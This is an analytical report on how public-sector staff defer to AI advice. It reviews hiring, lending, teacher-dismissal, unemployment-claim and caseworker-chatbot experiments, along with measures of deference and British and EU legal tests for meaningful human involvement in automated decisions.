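The Commission has described the result in two ways that seem to conflict. An early summary by its EU Policy Lab, *Fair decision-making* (2024), reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice". A later one, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the tool was fair.

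The full results support both statements. Even when the tool graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. People who paid no attention to the grades and had no other reason to agree with them would have done so 50% of the time. If a share *s* of choices followed the tool and the rest were even splits, then

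s + (1 − s) × 0.5 = 0.55, so s = 0.10

On this rough model, the strongest advice determined about one in ten of participants' choices. The figure was similar for both versions.

They could have earned more by following the tool, as the averages show.

| | Discriminatory tool | Fair tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by the people participants hired | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums done by the people the tool recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |
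| Points repaid by the people participants lent to | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Points repaid by the people the tool recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

The reward for following the hiring tools was small. Each extra sum was worth 4 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30, so someone who always followed the tool would have gained about 22 cents on average with the fair one and about 84 cents with the discriminatory one. These figures may be too high, because the tools were trained on the same applicants they graded.

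Participants rated the two versions as about equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. An agency therefore can't assume that a warning about bias will make staff more critical of a tool. Participants who said they had relied on the tool were no more likely to have followed it, which is a good reason not to measure deference by asking staff.

### What the advice did to bias

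Without a tool, participants favoured women and Germans, though the bankers among them showed no clear preference for either. The fair version of the tool removed the preference for women, so the gender bias it reduced was against men, which readers of the summaries might not expect. The discriminatory version pushed choices towards men, and among male participants it turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

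The fair version did not reduce nationality bias. German participants still favoured Germans when they used it. The discriminatory version increased the bias against Italians, even among Italian participants, who had shown none without a tool.

Advice that people mostly ignored could still change these patterns, and with about 5,700 choices in each group, a shift of a few percentage points would be visible. It remains unexplained why a tool that graded neither gender nor nationality reduced bias on only one of them.

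The conference version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that people followed the discriminatory tool more often when it shared their preferences. This pattern could occur even without selective adherence. Suppose that, with no tool, people who prefer men choose the man 60% of the time and people who prefer women choose him 40% of the time. If a tool recommends the man and raises both figures by 5 points, the first group agrees with the tool 65% of the time and the second 45%, although the advice moved both groups equally.

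The detailed results mostly fit this simpler account. Stated preferences affected choices about as much with either version of the tool as with no tool.

The economist T. A. Khan has argued that a fair tool could help a biased person discriminate more precisely by giving them accurate advice. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman is better by at least 2 units. If the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6, a manager with an accurate tool sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without the tool, the manager might misjudge the woman as an 8 and the man as a 5, and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, but their test was weak because people seldom followed the tool, so it could do little to make their judgements more accurate.

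### Advice from an algorithm or from a person

The Joint Research Centre compared using a tool with using none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert by changing only the source of the advice.

Participants imagined sitting on a Dutch school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens because they can serve on these boards. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short comment and a score out of 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst comment, so participants could not follow both the scores and the comments.

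| Let go the teacher with the lowest score | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The source of the advice made almost no difference among citizens. Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the consultants' advice, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Most participants in every group instead let go of the teacher with the worst comment. None of the experiments found the extra trust in algorithms that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were testing for.

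People could defer too much to both algorithms and consultants, and a comparison between the two would then show no difference, so this result does not rule out automation bias. The task also had no right answer. Participants read that the scores were 95% accurate, and anyone who believed this had a decent reason to trust a score over a brief comment. The low figures could therefore reflect healthy independence or a failure to use good evidence. The experiments also had no group that decided without a score. Such a group would have shown more directly how much the scores affected decisions.

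### Does a stereotype make advice more persuasive?

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For about half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the Moroccan surname El Amrani instead of a Dutch one. If participants showed this tendency, they should let her go more often when she had the Moroccan surname. The analysis covered only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

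| Let go the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, citizens let the teacher with the Moroccan name go 12.3% of the time and the one with the Dutch name 8.6% of the time. The evidence for a difference is borderline, with a p-value of 0.042 in the researchers' planned one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and 0.083 in an ordinary two-sided test.

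Nearly all of the difference came from participants who saw consultants' scores. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the difference was 1 percentage point, and the group sizes imply a confidence interval from roughly −5 to 7. The gap between the two effects could be due to chance, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence applies to both sources. But the data are also compatible with no selective adherence to the algorithm.

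Only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name, so participants may also have been harsher on her because of her name, whatever her score. To test this, the experiment would need to give the name to a teacher with a high score as well. If participants let the teacher with the Moroccan name go 4 percentage points more often at every score, that would be ordinary discrimination. If they did so only when her score was low, the stereotype would have made the advice more persuasive.

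American research on risk scores in criminal cases comes closer to this comparison. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite two experiments by Green and Chen in which lay participants followed a score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. They also cite Stevenson's study of court records in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for Black ones. Stevenson studied real judges, but defendants with the same score may have differed in other ways that the judges could see.

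### The childcare benefits scandal

Civil servants did the opposite, and were less likely to let go of the teacher with the Moroccan name than the one with the Dutch name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after a childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to find incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims for these benefits. It gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. An official had to review each flagged claim, but Amnesty International reports that the official received no information about why the score was high. The authorities suspended payments and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and families fell into debt or lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government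 resigned the following month.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an example of human and algorithmic bias reinforcing each other. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, but this does not show selective adherence. Detecting that would require comparing how officials treated Dutch and non-Dutch parents who had the same score and similar claims.

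The scandal probably influenced the civil servants' answers. A third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This 1.9-point gap is half the gap among all civil servants, which is consistent with the scandal having influenced answers but does not prove it.

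Two other explanations are hard to exclude. Civil servants may differ from the public in training or attitudes, and they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly as a government-owned research programme had invited them. The third experiment changed both the participants and the date, so it can't separate the effect of being a civil servant from the effect of the scandal. Surveying citizens again in February 2021 would have helped. The civil servants also favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name when the score came from consultants, which suggests they were wary of discrimination in general as well as of algorithms.

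### Measuring one person's response to advice

These experiments compare groups, because participants gave only one answer to each case. To measure how a particular adjudicator responds to advice, an evaluator needs that adjudicator's answers both before and after the advice appears.

When the answer is a number, the evaluator can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

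Suppose an adjudicator thinks a disabled claimant needs 10 hours of home care a week. The tool suggests 20, and the adjudicator settles on 14. The weight on the advice is the 4-hour change divided by the 10-hour gap between the first estimate and the advice, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the adjudicator ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it.

Like the switch fraction, the weight does not measure whether the advice was right, so an evaluator has to average it separately for good and bad advice. An average can also hide differences in how people use advice. A person who moves halfway towards the advice on every claim scores the same 0.5 as one who adopts it on half the claims and ignores it on the others.

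The formula is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. If the adjudicator starts at 19, sees advice of 20 and ends at 17, the weight is −2, and one such case can distort an average. If she starts at 20, the formula divides by zero. People also change their minds without any advice, so it helps to ask for a second answer on some claims where the tool shows none.

Decisions to approve or refuse a claim need the two measures introduced earlier. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right rejects wrong advice. In this invented example, two adjudicators each disagree with the tool on 40 claims. The tool is right on 20 of them and the adjudicator is right on the other 20.

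| | Adjudicator D | Adjudicator E |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Refuses wrong advice | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right final decisions | 22 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

A report needs to give both measures, because someone can score perfectly on either one without judging the advice. D rejects all wrong advice by never changing an answer, and E accepts all right advice by always switching.

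The two measures together do not show who makes better decisions with a particular tool, because that also depends on how often the tool is right. If the tool were right on 36 of the 40 disagreements, D would make about 33 right decisions and E only 18, at the same rates as before. Claimants would then be better off with D, even though E is more independent.

Staff who see the advice from the start have no first answer to compare with their final one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) offers two simpler measures for this case. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that the person rejects. These measures need less data, but undercorrection counts both people whom the tool misled and people who would have made the same mistake without it.

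#### Future officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with people training for official roles. The researchers gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task. They recorded each cadet's first answer, provided advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let the cadet change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task.

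The cadets were better than the public at judging when to rely on the algorithm and when not to, which suggests that results from the public may not carry over to trained staff. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which could explain the difference, but people who choose a military academy may already differ from the public. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. They were also still students, so the result is weak evidence about officers with years of service.

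### What short fictional cases leave out

The short fictional cases in such experiments, called vignettes, simplify the task, the interface and people's accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with all three.

#### Workload

The Dutch participants saw the score and the contradicting comment together in one small table. An adjudicator might have to read to page 30 of a medical report before finding that the tool is wrong. Automation bias includes failing to look for such evidence, and an experiment can't detect that failure if it shows participants the evidence.

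Gaudeul and colleagues also excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded citizens who took less than three. This is sensible in a survey, where fast answers are often careless. In a benefits office, however, the people who rush through a long queue may be the most likely to accept whatever advice the tool gives.

Beck and colleagues directly tested the effect of one kind of extra work by asking 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them. The extra step led people to reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so overall accuracy did not suffer. This supports the view that paperwork helped keep overrides rare in Polish job centres, where staff had to type a justification.

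The type of mistake mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. Benefits adjudicators know their rules far better than online workers know emissions accounting, but an agency still should not take success at spotting typing errors as evidence that its staff would notice a misapplied eligibility rule.

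#### Consequences

The hiring professionals earned an average of €6.00 from their choice of applicant, and the bankers earned €4.40. The Dutch participants decided the future of fictional teachers. By contrast, the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had minutes to decide whether to investigate real families.

Real consequences could make adjudicators rely on the tool more or less. An adjudicator who will have to face an angry claimant or an appeal may read the file more carefully, while one who expects blame for overruling the tool may follow it to be safe. In follow-up interviews, some of the hiring and lending professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they generally put their employer's view ahead of their own idea of fairness. An experiment without an employer can't measure how much that affects their decisions.

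#### Long exposure

The Joint Research Centre's participants made 12 choices with a tool that was new to them, and the Dutch participants made one. Adjudicators may use the same tool for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of an accurate tool may therefore stop checking its advice.

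Alon-Barkat and Busuioc offer this as one reason why their results differ from older research on aviation and healthcare, where people had long experience of reliable machines. They think deference could grow as officials get used to algorithms. Beck and colleagues found no clear difference in how people treated seven later suggestions whether the first three were wrong or right, so early impressions may matter less than people assume. But ten suggestions in one sitting are weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use, and in the morning-session study of child-protection teams, the score's effect faded as staff used it more.

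## Unemployment claims in Colorado: testing a tool that drafts text

The Dutch teachers each had a score and the job applicants each had a grade, so researchers could count how often people followed the advice. Software that writes text is harder to audit. If a tool drafts eight questions for a claimant and the adjudicator deletes two, rewords three and adds one, there is no single recommendation to accept or override.

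A draft can still influence the outcome, because it affects what the adjudicator finds out. Suppose a claimant who quit her job mentions in passing that the night shift was dangerously understaffed. Her answer to a question about staffing may show that she had a legally valid reason to quit. If the draft doesn't include that question and the adjudicator doesn't notice, the details won't be in the file. An expert who later decides the claim again from that file may well agree with a refusal, because the expert lacks the same facts.

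Summaries can also hide facts. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes how Rickman took 617 real long-term care records, changed only the gendered words, and had the same models summarise both versions. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* reports that Google's Gemma model emphasised men's physical and mental health more and described their needs more directly, for example by writing that a man "is disabled" where a woman "has health needs". Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. An adjudicator who relied on Gemma's summaries could underrate women's disabilities even while treating every summary alike.

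Britain's Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews. A minister told Parliament that staff who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). But specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. The time saved does not prove that the summaries work, because the pilot could not show whether staff who spent less time on the transcript would have noticed a bad one.

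### How the Colorado tool works

The best evidence on tools that draft text in benefits work comes from a randomised trial of one for unemployment claims. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built and tested the tool with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor, and they report the trial in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

To qualify, claimants must have earned enough and left their job through no fault of their own. The employer can dispute the claimant's account. If the two accounts conflict or lack detail, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both parties, and this fact-finding can take weeks. Many adjudicators kept their own lists of questions in spreadsheets and copied, pasted and edited the questions for each claim.

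The tool uses two language models. The first reads the claim and suggests topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chooses among these topics and can type further instructions. The second model then drafts questions, which she can edit, delete or add to. An adjudicator who rewrites every question, and so doesn't defer to the tool's wording, may still have accepted its list of topics without checking what it left out.

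The drafting model was trained on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. A larger model had first improved the examples' grammar and made their questions more specific. If those adjudicators tended to overlook some reasons for quitting, the tool probably would too. The tool was built on a version of Llama 3, but Rickman's result for that model is weak evidence about a version retrained on another task.

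### What the trial measured

Magesh and colleagues drew 200 claims from 94,279 past claims in which the worker had quit. They assigned each claim to four of eight adjudicators, two using the tool and two working without it. Adjudicators received ten claims a week and alternated between the two conditions, starting with one chosen at random. The trial produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned, because one adjudicator was promoted and left some claims unfinished.

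This design compares each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which matters when staff differ as much as Social Security judges do. Its weakness is that habits can carry over. An adjudicator who learns to ask about staffing while using the tool may keep asking the following week without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

Six quality reviewers and managers compared drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and judged which would be better to send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included the questions that staff had originally sent and drafts the model wrote without human editing.

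Adjudicators drafted only 4 seconds faster on average with the tool. With a p-value of 0.8, the true effect could be a saving or a loss of roughly half a minute. Adjudicators said that the tool helped them confirm quickly that an easy claim needed little work, but that editing took up the time they had saved on complex claims. Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, nevertheless refers in its article *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions".

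When adjudicators asked follow-up questions, they asked an average of 4.3 with the tool and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). They followed up on 87% of claims in both conditions, so the tool did not lead them to question more claimants. The extra questions did not clearly improve quality. In 750 comparisons between drafts written with and without the tool, reviewers showed no clear preference (p = 0.37).

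All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved them time. An agency that asked only whether staff liked the tool would have had a strong but misleading case for buying it.

The trial did not measure final eligibility decisions. Reviewers could judge whether the new questions looked sensible, but the claims were already closed, so nobody answered them. The researchers therefore could not see whether better questions would have led to more accurate decisions, fewer rounds of fact-finding or fewer appeals.

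The paper also gives no results by claimant group. The researchers made sure the sample varied by race, ethnicity, gender and preferred language, and they list demographic information among the data their models used, so it would be useful to know whether the tool added more questions for some groups than for others. The trial was probably too small to show this. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims came from Spanish speakers, with 80 drafts written with the tool and 80 without. If the number of questions had a standard deviation of 2.5, the tool's effect would have to differ by about 1.2 questions between Spanish speakers' claims and all other claims for the trial to detect the difference reliably. That is more than twice the average effect of 0.5.

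### Better than the past, but not better than the control group

The tool looked much better when reviewers compared its drafts with the questions that staff had originally sent.

| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone or original questions | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Trial adjudicator without the tool or original questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |
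| Trial adjudicator with the tool or without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Trial adjudicator with the tool or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |

The second row explains the apparent contradiction. Even without the tool, adjudicators in the trial wrote better questions than the original staff, so something else had raised the standard. A before-and-after study would have wrongly attributed that improvement to the tool.

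Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The department chose who took part, and those adjudicators may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog to clear, and the trial's screen showed the relevant information in one place. Finally, people often take more care when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations.

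The model's lead over the original questions is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper's discussion describes the model as having "significantly outperformed" them, but a p-value of 0.1 does not meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Reviewers may also have preferred the model's drafts for their polish, because the model was trained on questions with corrected grammar, while staff wrote the originals in a hurry. Reviewers could therefore have chosen a model draft that didn't ask about anything new.

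Magesh and colleagues argue that the tool would probably improve quality in practice, especially when an agency has a backlog and many new staff. That is plausible, since the model's drafts don't get worse when the queue grows. But busy adjudicators might edit the drafts less, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. To test whether the tool improves quality in practice, an agency would have to randomise access to it during ordinary work, with the same backlog for adjudicators who have the tool and those who don't.

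### Did the tool make adjudicators more alike?

Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed, and five said it did so rarely or sometimes. Those two asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and in 96 comparisons reviewers strongly preferred the drafts the two adjudicators had written with it. Their drafts had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but this gap disappeared with it.

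This is promising for an agency that wants to reduce noise, but it is based on two people. The 96 comparisons give a good idea of how those two worked during the trial but are weak evidence of how other people would work. The researchers also grouped adjudicators by what they said about the tool after using it. Adjudicators whose drafts happened to go well with the tool would be more likely to say it had helped, so even a useless tool could appear to help the group that praised it.

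The paper suggests that the tool may help less experienced adjudicators, but the two groups were based on survey answers, not experience. Evaluators could better test this by ranking more adjudicators on the quality of early drafts written without the tool, then measuring the tool's effect on later claims. They should also check that drafts written with the tool don't all miss the same topics.

### How to measure deference in a draft

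Adjudicators used the model's draft without changes 22% of the time and wrote something almost entirely different 1% of the time. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there was little evidence of automation bias or aversion to the tool. Adjudicators usually edited the drafts, and the reviewers' preferences show that their edits improved them. But the amount of editing is an imperfect measure of bias, because an unedited draft may have been good enough to send and a heavily edited one may still have omitted the most important topic.

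The researchers measured editing by how many short sequences of text the two versions shared. Similar measures are common in research on AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. They are easy to compute, but they don't give more weight to important changes. Changing "Why did you quit?" to "Did you quit?" removes only one word, but the new wording no longer assumes that the claimant quit. Rewriting a whole paragraph in a friendlier tone would count as a larger edit, even though it may change nothing important.

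#### Share of the draft kept

Counting sentences is a little more informative. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, studied 13 climate scientists who used an AI system to write a report on Atlantic Ocean currents. They matched sentences in the AI draft with sentences in the final report that covered the same theme, and calculated two shares:

retention = draft sentences with a match in the final text ÷ all draft sentences

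intervention = final sentences with no match in the draft ÷ all final sentences

Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 had a match in the final report, so retention was 93.9%. But 168 of the final report's 288 sentences had no match in the draft, so intervention was 58.3%. The scientists had written more than half of the report's content, though someone who saw only the retention figure might have concluded that they had mostly accepted the draft.

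A match requires only a shared theme, so a sentence that contradicts the draft can still count as retained. The scientists rejected the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening, and a retention measure could easily miss such a correction. An evaluator needs to read at least a sample of the matched sentences.

#### Edits of substance

Another approach is to compare the draft with what an expert would have written without it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this for replies to patients. They counted what a clinician would have to add to the AI draft and delete from it, both by specific content and by broader theme, such as questions about symptoms. In one set of messages, basic drafts covered 74% of the themes in the clinicians' replies but only 26% of the specific content. The models were particularly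 weak at asking patients for more information, which is the main purpose of fact-finding in a benefit claim.

This comparison shows how much editing a draft needs, but to measure deference, an evaluator must also check whether staff make those edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

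Frequent editing would not rule out such lapses. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye doctors who edited AI answers about cataract surgery. Much of the editing adapted general advice to local practice and patients' expectations. An adjudicator might likewise personalise every letter without checking its facts. Colorado's editing figures can't rule this out, because nobody recorded which drafts contained mistakes.

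#### Issues the draft omitted

For fact-finding, the most useful measure is whether adjudicators raise issues that the draft leaves out. An evaluator can adapt the influence score to a single topic:

influence = P(adjudicator asks about the topic, when the draft includes it) − P(adjudicator asks about it, when the draft omits it)

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims where unsafe staffing matters, adjudicators ask about it in 90 if the draft includes it and in 35 if the draft omits it, so the draft's influence is 0.55. If adjudicators with no draft ask about it in 60 claims, that score has two parts. Including the issue usefully reminds adjudicators to ask about it in 30 more claims (0.30), while omitting it leads them to miss it in 25 claims where they would have asked on their own (0.25).

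The Colorado data might allow a rough test of the harmful part without a new trial, because two adjudicators worked on each claim with the tool and two without it. An evaluator could list the relevant topics that the first unaided adjudicator raised but the tool did not suggest. If the second unaided adjudicator raised 50% of those topics and the adjudicators with the tool raised only 30%, the tool's omissions would have narrowed their questions. The first unaided adjudicator can't be part of the comparison, because that person raised every topic on the list.

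### A chatbot with known mistakes in Los Angeles

A trial in Los Angeles did measure what happens when generated text is wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. Auditors who check food assistance decisions had verified the correct answers, which gave the trial a firm reference that the Colorado trial lacked.

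A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without suggestions and 70% with them. They answered 57% correctly with the least accurate chatbots and 76% with the most accurate.

For 35 questions, the researchers had both a right suggestion and a plausible wrong one. The last column below is a calculation from their results. It gives the accuracy at which a chatbot's right suggestions would help just enough to make up for the harm from its wrong ones:

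break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (loss from a wrong suggestion + gain from a right one)

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

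Even a poor chatbot helps with hard questions, because caseworkers knew little about them to begin with. But a chatbot that is right four times in five does slightly more harm than good on easy questions. Caseworkers would mostly have answered these correctly by themselves, so the fall from 75% to 30% is strong evidence that they deferred to the chatbot.

Only four questions counted as easy, so the figures for them need some caution. The researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had done, so some probably counted as easy partly because the control group got lucky. That would exaggerate the harm on easy questions and the benefit on hard ones. The researchers also picked their most plausible wrong suggestions, which may be harder to catch than a chatbot's typical mistakes.

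Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. They therefore also left good advice unused, scoring 76% with the most accurate chatbots when accepting every suggestion would have given them at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues consider this unused advice the bigger problem as chatbots improve. That is right for average accuracy, but an eligible person may still not apply because a caseworker repeated a chatbot's mistake.

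The trial included a small test of bias. For most questions, the researchers varied the imaginary client's age or gender in ways that did not affect the right answer. These changes made no significant difference to caseworkers' accuracy, with or without suggestions. The researchers did not vary race or language.

Other features of the trial may have made caseworkers more likely to defer to the suggestions. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and 37% failed an attention check. Only 4% were very familiar with the material, since they help clients with many programmes. Adjudicators who work on one programme and can look up the rules might be better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

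*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, summarises the research for Nava, the company that developed the chatbot. It highlights an average improvement in accuracy of 40%, apparently a relative figure, but omits how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. It also describes a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers could use the real chatbot in their jobs. About 65% of them used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. In the trial a suggestion appeared beside every question, but staff in the pilot chose when to ask. If they asked mainly about rules they didn't know, they would have avoided much of the harm from wrong suggestions on easy questions. An adjudicator can't limit suggestions in this way if the software drafts something for every claim.

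## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement in Britain and the European Union

In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers gave every answer themselves but often repeated the chatbot's mistakes. If an adjudicator refuses a claim under that kind of influence, a regulator or court may have to decide whether the adjudicator's involvement was meaningful. That determines whether the refusal counts as a human decision or an automated one, and therefore which rights the claimant has.

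Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands have published criteria for meaningful human involvement, and the EU's AI Act adds separate duties on human oversight. Most of these tests concern the conditions in which staff work, such as their training, authority and time, and few concern what staff do with a tool's output.

### The British rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, but new provisions replaced it on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Organisations there may now make such decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

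The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, interprets the new rules in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), draft guidance dated 31 March. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so disputes in benefits cases will mostly be about what the adjudicator did.

Whether the adjudicator's involvement was meaningful matters most in disability claims, because stricter limits apply to solely automated decisions that use health data. For these decisions, the agency needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that provides for the decision. If the agency has neither basis and the adjudicator's involvement was not meaningful, the decision is unlawful. In a claim without health data or other sensitive information,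 a lack of meaningful involvement mainly means that the agency owed the claimant the safeguards.

The guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO consultation page, 2026), and the ICO's online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), describes the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that took effect on 12 May. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026), but the ICO was accepting evidence for it until 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). The code will matter more than the guidance in a dispute, because the ICO will take the code into account when enforcing the law.

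### Five criteria and the evidence for them

The draft guidance lists five criteria for meaningful involvement and describes the list as non-exhaustive. The table pairs each criterion with evidence a benefits agency could collect.

| What the person should do or have | Possible evidence | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Times at which staff opened the file and issued the decision | Condition and behaviour |
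| Be able to influence the outcome | Cases in which staff changed the tool's output and the change took effect | Condition |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Written powers, approval rules, managers' responses to past overrides | Condition |
| Have the training to understand the tool's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Training records, a quiz on the tool's known weaknesses | Condition |
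| Take the relevant data and factors into account | Logs of documents opened, decisions on files where the tool is wrong | Behaviour |

An agency could meet most of the requirements in the table with paperwork, but paperwork can mislead. Polish counsellors had formal authority to change a profile before it took effect but changed only about one in 170. *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (TechDispatch, 2025), a paper from the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An auditor who only read the rules would have missed that counsellors in some offices lacked this authority in practice. The auditor would have found this by asking the managers, or by asking counsellors what had happened after their last override.

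Rijo notes that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. All five criteria are things a person "should" do or have, but the involvement "must" be active and "must" come before the agency applies the decision. An agency that falls short on training could therefore argue that its staff were still meaningfully involved. An agency that reviews refusals only after sending them could not make that argument.

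Under the timing rule, designing the tool or entering the data it processes does not count as human involvement. A review held only after a complaint does not turn the original decision into a human one. The rule could also matter for tools that flag claims, because the flag may take effect before anyone looks at the file. The British advances model, for example, pauses the payment. The ICO's draft gives a frozen bank account as an example of an automated step that can be significant in itself. Whether a short delay to a benefit payment is also significant would probably depend on how long it lasts and how badly the claimant needs the money.

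Agencies must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. This requirement seems sensible, but agencies must still work out for themselves how much more review a complicated score needs than a simple income check.

### Spot checks, logs and caseloads

The ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement. If a tool refuses 10,000 claims and staff check 500 of them, nobody has reviewed the other 9,500. If adjudicators have reviewed all 10,000, however, rechecking a random 500 can show how well they did it.

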